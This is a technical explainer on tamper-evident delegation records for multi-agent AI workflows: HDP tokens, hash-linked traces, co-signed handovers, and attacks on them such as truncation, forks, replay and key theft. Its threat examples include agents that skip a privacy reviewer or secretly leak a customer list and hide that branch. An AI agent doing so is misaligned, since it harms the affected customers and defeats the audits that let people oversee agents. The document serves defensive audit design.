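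An altered signature can cause trouble while a task is still running. When the data agent hands over to the writer, σ₂ is the last signature, and an outsider on the network could alter it. If the issuer's own check wrongly accepts the altered σ₂, the issuer signs hop 3 over a list that contains it, and the finished token verifies in any program with the same flaw. The data agent's stored copy still has the original σ₂, so anyone who compares the hashes of the two copies would find a mismatch and might suspect a changed history, although the hop records are identical.

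Flaws of this kind still turn up in widely used software. In August 2026, werner reported in *EdDSA verifier accepts non-canonical S plus the group order* that the encryption software GnuPG accepted S + L, and a developer added the missing comparison. The remote login program PuTTY had the same flaw from version 0.68 until version 0.84 fixed it. Its developers do not consider the flaw a vulnerability in PuTTY, partly because the server's later signature covers the whole certificate and no longer verifies if an attacker alters a signature inside it. The same reasoning applies to chains.

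The Tor Project mailing-list post *HS desc replay protection and ed25519 malleability* describes two implementations that make a weaker check, requiring only that S be below 2²⁵³. By the poster's calculation, this usually allows L to be added to S once but not twice.

### The theorem for hash links

Laws and colleagues' Theorem 1 is the counterpart of the prefix guarantee for hash links. For an honest agent's message m, prev(m) is the message whose hash the agent included when signing m. An attacker has a negligible chance of getting a false trace accepted. The proof treats the two kinds of false trace separately.

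Suppose the auditor accepts a message mᵢ that the data agent never signed. The signature is valid for the hash H(mᵢ). If the data agent never signed this hash, the attacker has forged a signature. If it did sign the hash, it was signing a different message, and the two messages are a collision for H.

Suppose instead that mᵢ is genuine but follows a false message m′ᵢ₋₁. The auditor accepts the link only if

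H(m′ᵢ₋₁) = H(prev(mᵢ)).

The two messages differ and have the same hash, so this too is a collision.

The two cases give a rough bound on the attacker's chance of causing a false trace. It is at most N × p + q, where p is the chance of forging a signature under one given key, q is the chance of finding a collision and N is the number of honest keys. The factor N comes from a general result, cited by Brendel and colleagues, that attacking N keys at once makes success at most N times as likely. In Alice's task N is at most 5, for Alice and the four agents, so the factor makes no practical difference. The theorem requires only ordinary unforgeability, because the hashes cover messages without their signatures.

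Unlike the prefix guarantee, Theorem 1 holds even when the attacker runs agents with their own keys, but it protects only honest agents' messages. A dishonest writer could drop the data agent's message m₂ and sign a new message containing H(m₁) and the step number 2. All signatures and hashes would then be correct, and no honest agent's message would be out of place, so the theorem does not exclude this trace. The auditor rejects it because a separate rule requires the receiver named in each message to send the next one. The receiver named in m₁ is the data agent, but the next message comes from the writer.

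### 27,000 invalid presentations

These proofs help only if the verifier's code performs every check they assume. Liu and Yu tested this in August 2026 on a Python prototype with three designs. In the first, each record contains a signed hash of its parent. The second replaces the parent hash with a single hash computed from a tree of all the earlier records. The third requires both organisations to sign whenever a task passes between them.

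The tests covered four kinds of edit:

- inserting a record that has no genuine parent
- removing a middle record and reconnecting the rest
- moving a record from one chain to another
- revising an early record after later ones exist

In a fifth kind of test, an agent creates more subtasks than a signed limit allows, without editing anything. The tests do not include swapping two records.

Liu and Yu first ran all five tests 1,000 times on each design with only the delegation-path checks switched on, producing 15,000 invalid presentations. They then ran the four edits 1,000 times per design with the complete verifier, which also checks things like expiry times and the hashes of the agents' outputs, producing another 12,000. The verifier accepted none of the 27,000 invalid presentations, of which 24,000 were edits. An unexpected program error would have stopped the experiment, so crashes could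 not count as rejections.

A verifier that rejected every chain would also catch all tampering, so tests on untampered chains are just as important. Liu and Yu ran 1,000 trials of a workflow with a planner, a researcher and a writer, using the parent-hash design, and the verifier accepted every chain.

None of the edits is an attempt to break Ed25519 or SHA-256. A valid signature is so unlikely to arise by chance that 27,000 failures would be no surprise even if the scheme were a billion times weaker than cryptographers believe. For 1,000 trials without a success, the statistical upper bound on the acceptance rate is 0.38%, which would be far too high for a signature scheme. Liu and Yu state that the result is not a security bound.

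The tests can reveal a missing or faulty check in the code. If a programmer had forgotten to compare the parent hash, most of the 1,000 trials for the relevant edit would probably have succeeded. The variety of edits therefore matters more than the number of repetitions, and the tests find only the errors that somebody thought to look for. None of the edits adds L to a signature, so a verifier with GnuPG's flaw would also have rejected all 27,000. In older experiments, language models looked for attacks, but Liu and Yu no longer treat the results as evidence because the archive lacks the prompts and the format has since changed.

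### What a failed check leaves open

If the signature on hop 2 fails, the auditor has to find the original text elsewhere, perhaps in the data agent's own log. The auditor can confirm that a copy is the right one by putting it back in the chain and checking that all four hops verify again.

A failed signature often does not show what kind of edit took place. If the hops are renumbered afterwards, altering hop 2, removing it or swapping it with hop 3 makes the second hop signature fail. In HDP all later signatures fail as well, so the auditor cannot tell whether the remaining hops are genuine. With hash links, the auditor can still verify the writer's and the mail agent's messages individually. The cause may also be accidental, such as a program storing an accented letter in a different form.

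The failed check also does not identify who changed the token. It could be anyone who handled the token after the issuer signed hop 2, including the operators of the writer and the mail agent and anyone with access to the archive. If the writer rejects a message from the data agent because of a bad signature, the data agent may have sent a faulty message, or the writer may have damaged a good one to accuse the data agent. According to Laws and colleagues, only a trusted third party that observed every exchange could distinguish the two cases, so their auditor lists both agents as suspects.

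## Cutting off the end, forking and replaying a chain

The only edit that the prefix guarantee still allows an attacker without a key is cutting off the end of the chain. Suppose the mail agent's operator wants to disappear from the history of Alice's report. The operator opens the finished HDP token in a text editor and deletes the record of hop 4. An auditor then runs the seven checks of the March draft, with the corrected rule for the root signature.

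| Check | Result for the shortened token |
|---|---|
| Version | still 0.1 |
| Expiry | the time is in the header, which has not changed |
| Root signature | covers an empty chain, so the number of hops does not affect it |
| Hop numbers | 1, 2, 3, without a gap |
| Hop signatures | the lists for hops 1 to 3 contain nothing from hop 4 |
| Maximum number of hops | three hops, with a limit of four |
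| Session | the identifier is in the header, which has not changed |

The token passes all seven. Only σ₄ covered the mail agent's record, and the operator deleted both. The October rules accept the shortened token too, because its parent numbers and timestamps are still in order.

Cutting hops off the end is the exception to Helixar's claim that removing any hop makes a signature check fail. The length limit doesn't help detect the cut, because `max_hops` is only a maximum and a complete chain can be shorter. For example, the complete example token in Helixar's draft has two hops and a limit of three.

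An auditor who checks only the token sees a history that ends with the writer. Alice asked for an email and the mail server logged one, so a careful auditor would suspect a missing hop, but the token doesn't prove that one was removed.

Any chain that grows hop by hop has this weakness if a verifier can check it at every stage. The three-hop token was the complete, correct history until the mail agent added its record, and the shortened token is byte-for-byte identical to it. A verifier needs extra information to tell the two apart, such as a sign that another hop should follow or a copy of the chain from somewhere else.

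### Naming the next recipient

In the hash-linked traces of Laws and colleagues, every message names its receiver, and the auditor accepts a trace as complete only if the last message goes to the user and contains the result. If somebody deletes m₄ from Alice's trace, the trace ends with m₃, which the writer sent to the mail agent, so the auditor can see that the mail agent should have signed the next message. If m₃ is deleted as well, the last message is m₂, which names the writer as receiver, so the trace still looks unfinished.

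A trace can also be unfinished because the task stalled. If no result reaches the user by the deadline, the auditor asks each agent for the longest trace it has seen. Suppose the longest valid one ends with m₃. Laws and colleagues prove that the writer or the mail agent must then be malicious, provided messages between honest agents always arrive and honest agents respond in time. Real networks lose messages, so an auditor would first have to rule out an ordinary failure.

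During the task, the receiver's name also stops an outsider from cutting the trace back to m₂ and passing it to the mail agent, because agents reject messages that name a different receiver. BGPsec, which adds signatures to the route announcements that internet networks exchange, has a similar target field. Each network signs the path so far together with the number of the neighbour that will receive the announcement.

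Researchers met the same problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, programs that moved from server to server and carried their results with them. *Protecting the Computation Results of Free-Roaming Agents* (Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü, 1998) considers a program that collects offers from several shops. A dishonest shop could delete competitors' offers before sending the program on. Resistance to such cuts became known as truncation resilience. In the paper's protocols, each shop signs its offer together with a hash of the previous record and the next shop's identity.

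A closing message helps only if the rules require one. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes an identity protocol in which the last agent may add a record of the result. Because this record is optional, an auditor cannot conclude anything from its absence.

Even with a mandatory closing message, the writer can end the chain early by signing a different m₃ that goes to Alice and contains a finished report. Together with m₀, m₁ and m₂, this message forms a trace that looks complete but does not mention the mail agent. An outsider can't do this, because m₂ names the writer as the next sender. But the writer takes a risk, because it has now signed two different messages for step 3.

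### Counting the records

Liu and Yu list truncation among the threats their verifier handles. Each record contains a signed depth, and the verifier rejects a path if the number of records differs from the declared depth. Suppose Alice's chain has four hops, with depths 1 to 4. If an attacker presents only hops 2, 3 and 4, the verifier counts three records but reads a depth of 4 in the last one, so it rejects the path.

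If the attacker deletes hop 4 instead, the verifier counts three records and reads a depth of 3 in the writer's record, so the path passes. A signed depth therefore detects missing ancestors, as HDP's hop numbers already do, but not a missing last record.

The depth is more useful in the case Liu and Yu consider, where an investigator starts from an output and asks for its history. Their records include a hash of the output, so an investigator with the leaked email would need a record whose hash matches it, and the writer's record would not match. The attacker would have to withhold the email's whole history, which is more conspicuous than presenting a shortened one.

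### Keeping a copy outside the chain

An auditor can also compare the chain with a record kept by someone else. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes an append-only log, where people can add entries but cannot remove them without detection. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, and Nelson's company, Authproof, offers a hosted version of the protocol.

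Before an agent starts, the user signs a receipt that lists the permitted actions, and the log must return confirmation that it contains the receipt. Each action then gets an entry in an action log. The entry includes the hash of the receipt, the action's type and destination, a hash of its content, a trusted timestamp and the hash of the previous entry. The agent signs the whole entry.

Nelson points out that the hash links alone do not protect against truncation or an operator who shows different people different versions of the log. The draft therefore recommends submitting roots of the action log to a second log that independent parties monitor. A root is a single hash that stands for all entries so far.

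Suppose the mail agent logs Alice's email and the company submits a root that covers this entry. If the company later presents a log that ends with the writer's entry, an auditor can compute that log's root and see that it doesn't match the submitted one. The monitors check that the auditor and the company see the same list of roots.

This protection begins only when a root reaches the monitored log. If the company submits one every hour, it can still delete entries made since the last submission. Nelson requires agents to wait until the user's receipt is in the log, but only recommends submitting the roots of the action log. A company can therefore follow the draft and still cut off its latest actions. Consulting an outside log also requires a network connection or a recent copy, whereas an HDP verifier can work offline with the issuer's public key.

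### Making the shorter token unusable

Anyone who can read Alice's four-hop HDP token can produce the three-hop version, because σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are still in it. Two access token formats, macaroons and Biscuit, avoid this by replacing the value that completes the token whenever somebody extends it.

Macaroons use an HMAC, a keyed hash that nobody can compute without the key. The server that issues the token has a secret key K. If id is the token's identifier and c₁ and c₂ are restrictions that later holders add, the values are

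```
t₀ = HMAC(K, id)
t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁)
t₂ = HMAC(t₁, c₂)
```

The final token contains id, c₁, c₂ and t₂. Whoever adds c₂ computes t₂ from it, using t₁ as the key, and then removes t₁ from the token. A later holder who wants to delete c₂ needs t₁, but cannot calculate it from t₂. The server starts from K, recomputes each value and compares the last one with t₂.

If each restriction described one hop, the mail agent could not remove the writer's entry. But an auditor from outside the company would need K to check the history, and anybody with K can create any token. Prakash gives verifiers' ability to forge tokens as a reason against using macaroons for agents.

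Biscuit achieves the same effect with public keys. The source code of *biscuit-auth 6.0.0*, a library for the format, shows that each block contains data, the next public key and a signature, and that the token ends with a proof. In an open token, which holders can still extend, the proof is the private key that belongs to the last public key. Suppose the agents add a block at each handover:

| Block | Added by | Names as next agent | Signed with | Contains |
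|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | issuer | planner | sk₀ | pk₁ |
| 1 | planner | data agent | sk₁ | pk₂ |
| 2 | data agent | writer | sk₂ | pk₃ |
| 3 | writer | mail agent | sk₃ | pk₄ |

The mail agent receives these four blocks and sk₄. If it deletes block 3, the last remaining block contains pk₃, so the shorter token needs a proof made with sk₃ to be valid. The mail agent cannot make that proof, because the writer signed block 3 with sk₃ and did not pass the key on.

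When the task is over, the mail agent can seal the token by replacing sk₄ with a signature made with sk₄. After that, nobody can extend the token, but anyone can still verify it. *Specification fixes and rewriting* (Geal, 2025), a draft revision of the Biscuit specification, describes the final step of verification, in which the verifier checks the signature in the proof with the public key from the last block. If somebody deletes block 3 from the archived token, the verifier uses pk₃ instead of pk₄ and the check fails.

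The writer can still bring back the shorter token, because it once held sk₃ and may have kept a copy. Under Biscuit's rules, holders should destroy such keys after use, but a dishonest agent can ignore this. This hardly matters for an access token, since the shorter token gives the writer only rights it already had. But if the token serves as a history, the writer can present the old one as proof that it never passed the task on.

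Who adds the record also matters. In the table, the writer adds the block naming the mail agent before the mail agent receives anything, whereas in HDP the receiving agent adds its own hop. In such a design, the mail agent starts with a valid three-hop token and can keep it, so replacing the secret would not stop the mail agent from leaving itself out.

### Two continuations of the same history

A fork arises when two different continuations of the same prefix exist. Suppose the writer sends copies of the three-hop token to the mail agent and to an archive agent. Each adds a hop 4, and the issuer signs both lists:

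```
P₄  = [σ₀, h₁*, h₂*, h₃*, h₄]
P₄′ = [σ₀, h₁*, h₂*, h₃*, h₄′]
```

Both tokens are genuine, so a verifier who receives only one finds nothing wrong with it. Detecting the fork requires comparing the two. This fork is harmless, but a dishonest agent can create one to show different histories to different people.

In version 0.1 of HDP, the issuer signs every hop, so it could prevent forks by recording the latest hop of each token and refusing to sign a second hop from the same point. Helixar's draft does not require the issuer to keep this record. When agents sign their own hops, no single party can block forks this way.

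Laws and colleagues therefore aim to identify whoever creates a fork. In their protocol, every honest agent records the task identifier and step number of each step it accepts, and rejects any message that repeats a recorded pair. It deletes a record only after the deadline, when it would reject a repeated message anyway for being late. So an honest agent signs at most one message for each step of a task.

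Suppose an auditor holds two different messages with the same task identifier, step number and sender, and both signatures are valid. An honest sender would have signed at most one of them, so someone else would have had to forge the other signature or find a hash collision. The sender is therefore malicious, except with the negligible probability that one of these happened. Laws and colleagues call this non-repudiable equivocation, because the sender's own signatures are the evidence.

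In Alice's task, the writer might send the mail agent a draft with customers' names and send Alice a clean report as if the task were finished. Both messages are numbered 3. If the mail agent also returns a result, Alice receives two results for one task and can forward both traces to the auditor. If the mail agent's result never reaches her, the auditor has to ask all permitted agents for their traces. An honest mail agent would then provide the writer's other message.

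The theorem does not cover forks that stay hidden. Laws and colleagues argue that a branch that never reaches an honest agent or the user cannot affect honest agents' work or the result. That is true of the report Alice receives, but the hidden branch can still have effects outside the system. Working together, the writer and the mail agent could send the customer list to a competitor and hide that branch. Laws and colleagues exclude such cooperation from their threat model.

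The proof also assumes that honest agents never lose their lists. If the writer's server crashes after sending m₃ and restarts from an old backup, the writer may repeat step 3 and sign a second message with a new timestamp. An auditor who applied the theorem would then wrongly call the writer malicious. To avoid this, an agent should save the signed message before sending it, and resend the same message if transmission fails.

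### Cutting out a detour

An agent that handles a task twice can remove everything that happened between its two turns. This follows from the rules of Laws and colleagues, which allow one agent to perform several steps. Suppose the company adds a reviewer that checks drafts for personal data, and the last part of the trace should look like this:

```
m₂: data agent → writer       sales figures and customer names
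m₃: writer     → reviewer     draft
m₄: reviewer   → writer       "remove the customer names"
m₅: writer     → mail agent   corrected draft
```

A dishonest writer can discard m₃ and m₄ after reading the reviewer's answer. It then signs a new message m₃′ to follow m₂ and uses it to send the uncorrected draft straight to the mail agent. The mail agent receives m₀, m₁, m₂ and m₃′. All signatures and hashes are correct, each receiver is the next sender, and the step numbers have no gap, so even full-trace verification doesn't reveal that a review took place.

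The theorem on trace integrity does not exclude this trace, because it protects only honest agents' messages. But the writer has created a fork by producing two messages for step 3, m₃ and m₃′. The reviewer still has m₃ and would give it to an auditor who asked. If Alice receives her report on time and notices nothing wrong, nobody has a reason to ask. To detect the fork, routine audits would have to collect traces from all permitted agents, including those that do not appear in the final trace.

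Two cooperating agents can remove every action recorded between them in the chain. The later agent passes the task back to the earlier one, which continues from its old copy of the chain. The protocols for mobile agents had the same weakness, since two dishonest shops could remove the offers that a mobile agent had collected between its visits to them.

To prevent the review from being skipped, a company could have the mail agent require the reviewer's signature on the exact draft it sends. The mail agent would then reject m₃′, because the reviewer never approved the uncorrected draft.

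### Branches that run in parallel

Some forks are intentional, as when the planner asks a calendar agent for the date of the team meeting while the data agent queries the database. HDP can record such a split, but it stores all hops in one list. If both agents extend their own copy of the planner's token at the same time, each adds a hop 2, which produces two separate tokens. To keep one token, they must add their hops one after the other.

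In the branching extension of the protocol by Laws and colleagues, the history is a directed acyclic graph: each message points to the messages it builds on, and the links never form a loop. When the writer combines the two agents' results, its message includes the hashes of both agents' messages, so removing either branch invalidates a link.

A branch that never joins the others has no such protection. Suppose the planner also asks a third agent to export the customer list, and the writer does not use the export. If somebody deletes the planner's message to the third agent and everything after it on that branch, no remaining message contains a hash of the deleted ones. This is truncation again, and a graph can have many ends where it can happen.

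Forks are also harder to recognise in a graph. The equivocation theorem relies on comparing messages with the same step number, but the extension replaces step numbers with references to earlier messages. The planner may legitimately sign several messages that build on Alice's request, so two such messages no longer prove misconduct. The planner could restore a test by signing a complete list of its subtasks before handing any of them over. An auditor could then check that every listed branch is present and treat any unlisted branch as unauthorised.

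Liu and Yu use a signed limit on the number of subtasks instead. The verifier keeps a counter for each parent record and rejects new children once the limit is reached. This stops an agent from creating fifty subtasks under a limit of three if one verifier checks them all, but two verifiers with separate counters could each accept three. The limit also doesn't show whether a branch is missing, since an agent may create fewer subtasks than the limit allows.

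### Presenting a genuine chain again

In a replay, an attacker presents a genuine chain a second time. Suppose an outsider copies the writer's request to the mail agent, including the HDP token, and sends it again ten minutes later. The signatures are still valid. If the mail agent accepts the request, Alice's team gets the report twice. Replaying a payment request could move money twice.

The copied token passes the expiry and session checks in Helixar's March draft, because tokens last 24 hours by default and Alice's session is probably still open after ten minutes. Helixar acknowledges that a stolen token remains useful within its session until it expires, and recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters most.

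Short token lifetimes can interrupt legitimate work. If the token lasts five minutes and the database query takes six, the mail agent has to reject the request. The issuer can then issue a new token with the old token's identifier in its signed header, to link the two parts of the history. Long tasks will need several renewals.

Expiry and session checks limit when and where a token is valid, but not how often it can be used, so the verifier must also record which steps it has accepted. In the protocol of Laws and colleagues, the mail agent rejects the second copy of step 3 of Alice's task because that step is already on its list. Sending the copy to another agent also fails, because the message names the mail agent as receiver. If the mail agent runs on several servers, they must share the list, or an attacker could replay the message once to each.

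Liu and Yu put a nonce, a random 128-bit number, into every record. A verifier that stores the nonces it has seen can reject a repeated record, and it did so in their test on three Amazon cloud servers. The prototype does not share nonces between verifiers, so another verifier would accept the same chain. But an auditor who shared the mail agent's store would reject Alice's genuine chain as a replay, because the mail agent had already recorded its nonces. Verifiers that only inspect a history therefore need a separate store.

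Nelson's draft describes its replay check in two incompatible ways. In the pseudocode, the verifier denies any receipt it has already seen in the same session. Since agents must verify the receipt before every action, this would allow only one action per receipt and session. In the explanation, the verifier denies a receipt only while another check of the same receipt is still running, so a replay one minute later would pass.

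Replaying a token that serves only as a record, as HDP's has since October, cannot trigger a second email, but it can still mislead an auditor. If the mail agent sends the report again the next day without permission, its operator could present the token from the first email as the authorization for the second. To catch this, the auditor has to compare the hop timestamps with the mail server's log, which would show that the second email was sent a day later. If the second email followed within seconds, the timestamps would hardly help, and the auditor would have to notice that two emails share one chain.

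## Who holds the signing keys

An attacker who has a signing key can do far more than cut off, fork or replay a chain. How much more depends on who signs the hop records. In HDP 0.1 the issuer signs every hop with one key. Other designs give each agent its own key, or require both parties to sign each handover.

### One key for every hop

The data agent signs nothing when it adds hop 2 to Alice's HDP token. Under Helixar's October revision, the hop signature therefore shows only that the issuer recorded a claim naming the data agent. The agent may never have agreed to the hop or known about it.

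The issuer signs the summary it receives, and the signing procedure has no step for checking which agent sent it. Unless the issuer's software adds such a check, the writer agent could submit a hop under the name `data-agent` and get a valid signature on it without stealing a key.

Whoever controls the issuer's key can rewrite everything. If Alice's company runs the issuer and wants to hide the query for names and addresses, it can replace h₂ with a harmless h₂′ and sign three new lists:

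```
P₂′ = [σ₀, h₁*, h₂′]
P₃′ = [σ₀, h₁*, h₂′*, h₃]
P₄′ = [σ₀, h₁*, h₂′*, h₃*, h₄]
```

Here h₂′* and h₃* contain the new signatures. The company needs no help from the agents, and the result passes every check. Changing Alice's request takes five new signatures instead of three. An auditor can discover the change only from a copy that the company doesn't control. Even then, the two copies show only that somebody used the issuer's key to sign both histories, not which history is true.

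A thief with the key can also choose the timestamps, so a token forged today can appear to date from last year. Helixar requires auditors to take known key thefts into account when they interpret a valid signature. Every token signed with a stolen key is in doubt unless someone else stored a copy or hash of it before the theft.

Helixar keeps a single issuer as the only signer mainly for simplicity. Only one party has to manage a signing key, and all timestamps come from one clock. The October revision cites OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs access. OAuth 1.0 required every client program to sign its requests, which developers found difficult, and OAuth 2.0 dropped the requirement. With a single issuer, though, agents can't extend a chain while the issuer is unreachable, and an issuer in one company has to sign on behalf of agents in another.

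Dalugoda's preprint has the same mismatch as the March draft, in which agents sign with their own keys but verifiers use the issuer's. According to the preprint, version 0.2 would introduce keys for individual agents, but that version had not appeared by 6 October 2026, when Helixar's latest revision still recognised only version 0.1. That revision describes agent keys as an option for an unnumbered future version, with issuer signing still the standard method.

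### A central service that checks before signing

A central signer can also refuse requests. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a preprint, describes a design for US federal agencies in which a Delegation Authority Service issues a token for each handover. Agents cannot sign tokens themselves. Before signing, the service checks that the receiving agent is registered and that the requested permissions are a subset of those the delegating agent has. It also compares the task description with the original request and checks applicable policies and the expiry time. Each token contains a hash of its parent, and the service stores every token.

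A compromised data agent therefore could not obtain a token that lets the mail agent do more than the data agent was allowed to delegate. HDP's issuer makes no comparable check.

The prototype signs with HMAC-SHA256, so, as with macaroons, anyone who can verify a token can also create one. This fits poorly with Patil's own example, a benefits case that passes through two agencies, a contractor and a cloud provider. All four must either ask the service whether a token is valid or share a key that lets any of them rewrite the history. Public-key signatures would solve this, but everyone would still depend on the service.

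Patil assumes that nobody has compromised the service and acknowledges that an attacker who did so could evade all seven of the framework's guarantees. An automated check of a formal model found no violation of six of the guarantees in about 2.7 million states. But Patil also says the guarantees depend on a correct implementation of the service, so the check doesn't show that they would hold if someone stole the service's key. Issuing a token took 8.9 milliseconds in tests on a Mac. A step with all checks took about 20 milliseconds, mostly because a language model had to compare the task with the original request.

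### A separate key for each agent

With separate keys, stealing one key no longer lets the thief rewrite the whole chain. In the simplest version, the agent that accepts a task signs its own hop record, which includes a hash of the previous record. Liu and Yu use this form as a baseline. Alice's chain then looks like this:

| Record | Signed by | Hash it contains |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | planner | hash of Alice's authorization |
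| r₂ | data agent | H(r₁) |
| r₃ | writer | H(r₂) |
| r₄ | mail agent | H(r₃) |

A thief with the data agent's key can replace r₂ with r₂′, which changes the query for names and addresses to a query for regional totals. The new signature is valid, and r₂′ still contains the correct hash of r₁. But the hash in r₃ doesn't match r₂′, and the thief can't correct it without the writer's key, so the thief has to discard r₃ and r₄.

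The thief can then present a chain that ends with r₂′, or add more steps in the data agent's name. To get a genuine record from the writer after r₂′, the thief would have to hand the task to the writer again, which would produce a new record with a later timestamp and might send Alice's team a second email. The original r₃ and r₄ would still exist wherever the writer's and mail agent's operators had stored them.

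An attacker therefore can't change anything before the last record signed with a key they lack. If the auditor requires the mail agent's record of the leaked email, a thief with only the data agent's key can't change any part of the chain. A thief with the writer's and the mail agent's keys can rewrite hops 3 and 4 but can't alter the records of hops 1 and 2. The thief could still remove the data agent from the history by attaching a new record from the writer directly to r₁.

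This applies only to changes made after the later agents have signed. An attacker who controls the data agent during the task can write a false r₂ from the start, and the writer's signature will then protect the false version.

The issuer's key also becomes less powerful. Its holder can still sign an authorization that Alice never gave, but can't attach the agents' existing records to it, because r₁ contains a hash of the original authorization.

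### Who decides which keys are genuine

Signed delegation chains don't help if an attacker can create new agents at will. Liu and Yu's verifier keeps a local list of approved operators' public keys, just as a web browser keeps a list of authorities it trusts to vouch for websites. If anyone could join the list, an attacker who controls the writer could generate a second key pair and register it to a formatting agent at a made-up company. The attacker could then add a hop in which that agent puts the customers' names into the report.

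If an attacker signed actions with a key listed for an invented company, every signature and hash would be correct, but investigators would blame a company that doesn't exist. Removing its key from the list wouldn't hurt the attacker. Generating a key pair takes a fraction of a millisecond, so the attacker could invent a thousand agents as easily as one (a Sybil attack).

Keys on a closed list can still be stolen. In Liu and Yu's prototype, a verifier can revoke a stolen key, but other verifiers don't learn of the revocation. The prototype checks only whether a key has been revoked, not when, so it would also reject records that the honest operator signed before the theft. Under Helixar's October revision, auditors instead keep old public keys and a history of any compromise. They can then decide which records to trust, provided there is independent evidence of when each record existed.

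Under Helixar's planned option for agent keys, each agent would use a fresh key for every task, and whoever delegates to it would sign that key into the chain. A verifier would start with the issuer's public key and learn the others from the chain, so it would not need a list of keys. A stolen key would be useful only for a short time, but Helixar has not yet worked out what should happen if someone steals a key during the task.

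But this option would also let a delegating agent invent the agents below it. The planner could generate a key, sign it into the chain as the data agent's, and use it to sign hop 2 itself. A verifier who knows only the issuer's public key would not detect this. Similarly, the holder of the issuer's key could invent every agent in the chain. Agents' signatures therefore protect against a dishonest issuer only if the verifier has another way to learn which keys belong to the agents.

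### Signatures from both parties

A single signature on a handover shows only that one party agreed to it. In the traces of Laws and colleagues, the delegating agent signs, so the writer can name the mail agent as receiver even if the mail agent never accepted the task. In Liu and Yu's baseline, the accepting agent signs, so it can claim that it received the task from anyone whose record it can see.

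Liu and Yu focus on false claims by the accepting side. Suppose Alice's company runs the planner and the data agent, a contractor runs the writer and the mail agent, and each company has one signing key. A thief with the contractor's key can forge a writer's record that contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address and names the data agent's record as its parent. The thief can compute the correct parent hash because the data agent's record is visible. The contractor's signature is also valid, so the verifier accepts a handover that Alice's company never approved. Replacing the parent hash with a hash computed from a tree of all earlier records doesn't help, because the thief can compute that too.

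Their third design adds a co-signature by the delegating party. Let v_A be the data agent's record and v_B the writer's. The two companies proceed as follows:

1. The contractor fills in v_B but leaves its list of co-signatures empty. Call this version v̄_B.
2. Both companies build the same transcript, τ = C(tag, H(v_A), v̄_B), where C is the canonical encoding and the tag is a fixed label for this type of signature.
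3. Alice's company computes Sign(sk_A, τ) and the contractor computes Sign(sk_B, τ).
4. The contractor adds both signatures to the record and signs the completed record once more.

The tag prevents anyone from reusing the signatures in another protocol. Because the transcript contains every other field of the writer's record, the contractor can't obtain a signature for a harmless handover and then change the details.

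One of those fields is the hash of the writer's output, so Alice's company can sign only after the output exists. In Liu and Yu's live test, the accepting agent's language model generated its text before the delegating party co-signed. A delegating party that refuses to sign at that point can prevent the agent from releasing its result with a valid record, but the agent has already done the work.

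### The edge-authorization game

Liu and Yu define the protection as a game between an attacker and a challenger. They call a handover an edge and draw it as a line between two records in a graph.

1. The challenger generates a key pair for every operator and gives the attacker one private key.
2. The attacker may obtain signatures from the other operators on transcripts of legitimate handovers.
3. The attacker wins by producing a handover between two operators that the verifier accepts, although the delegating operator still controls its own key and never signed that transcript.

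The theorem states that the attacker has only a negligible chance of winning against the co-signed design. The verifier accepts a handover only if it contains the delegating operator's signature on the transcript, so if that operator never signed the transcript, the attacker must have forged the signature. The proof also requires collision resistance, because the transcript contains only a hash of the parent record and a genuine co-signature might otherwise fit a different parent.

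An attacker who has the accepting operator's key wins against the two single-signature designs with probability 1, because that key is the only secret they need.

Liu and Yu assume strong unforgeability, but their argument seems to need only ordinary unforgeability, because the attacker must produce a signature on a transcript the operator never signed. The more important assumption is that operators sign only legitimate transcripts. If Alice's company runs a server that co-signs every request automatically, the thief can submit the false handover and receive a genuine signature. The theorem still holds, because the company did sign. To benefit from the design, the company has to compare each request with the tasks it delegated, and Liu and Yu leave that check to the application.

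### Collusion and handovers within one company

Two operators who collude can defeat co-signing, as can a thief who steals both keys. Alice's company and the contractor could sign a handover that never took place, and no verifier could tell it from a real one.

Co-signing also doesn't restrict what an operator does among its own agents, because Liu and Yu require two parties' signatures only when a task passes from one operator to another. The handover from the writer to the mail agent stays within the contractor, so the contractor can replace the mail agent's record until another operator signs a later record. It can't replace the writer's record in the same way, because Alice's company co-signed it.

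If Alice's company ran all four agents under one key, as many companies probably would, the co-signed design would add nothing, because the company could rewrite every hop, just as the holder of the issuer's key can in HDP 0.1. Separate keys for each agent would help only if no single administrator could use them all.

### What the second signature costs

On an Apple M1 Pro laptop, Liu and Yu measured how long it takes to check the links between records. Over 1,000 trials, the average was 24.3 microseconds for the linked records, 72.7 for the tree of hashes and 499.2 for the co-signed design. These times exclude checking each record's main signature.

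The paper's abstract gives the times per hop, but its evaluation section gives them for a history of depth five. The evaluation section is more likely to be right. Five handovers between operators have ten signatures on their transcripts, so each signature would take about 50 microseconds, within Dalugoda's limit of 100 for Ed25519. If the times were per hop, each of a handover's two signatures would take about 250 microseconds. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the complete verifier took 832 microseconds for three linked records in another test, though it checks much more than the signatures. If the times are for five hops, one hop takes about 5, 15 or 100 microseconds, depending on the design.

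In a live test, a delegating agent found another agent over a network protocol and sent it a task. The second agent called a tool and wrote an answer with a local language model. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Mean time | 95th percentile | Size of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signed records | 770.8 ms | 846.0 ms | 0 bytes |
| Accepting party signs | 826.2 ms | 941.1 ms | 1,868 bytes |
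| Both parties sign | 813.1 ms | 927.7 ms | 2,096 bytes |

Co-signing added 42.3 milliseconds, or 5.5%, compared with no records. The version with one signature was slower still despite doing less work, so random variation must explain at least part of the differences. The direct measurements are more informative. Creating the co-signed record took 11.6 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 16.7, compared with 681.3 for the language model. Everything ran on one computer, so these figures exclude delays between companies.

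Liu and Yu also ran the co-signed design on three Amazon servers in different zones. Over 1,000 trials, creating the record took 3.7 milliseconds and complete verification took 5.0 milliseconds. The test used neither encrypted connections nor a separate key management service, both of which would add time in practice.

Requiring the delegating party to be online is a bigger drawback than the computation. If its server is down or rejects the request to sign, the handover fails. The server must still be reachable when the other agent finishes the task, which could be hours later. If every operator is available 99% of the time and failures are independent, a chain with four handovers between operators gets all its co-signatures at the first attempt only about 96% of the time. Liu and Yu suggest queuing co-signature requests and using the less demanding linked records within a company. A hostile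 delegating party can also withhold its signature to block a task it did assign.

### What each attacker can change

The table assumes that the verifier makes every required check and has no other copy of the chain. For separate or shared signing, every row except the last also assumes a closed list of keys. Every attacker can also cut off the end of a chain if the format doesn't require a closing message.

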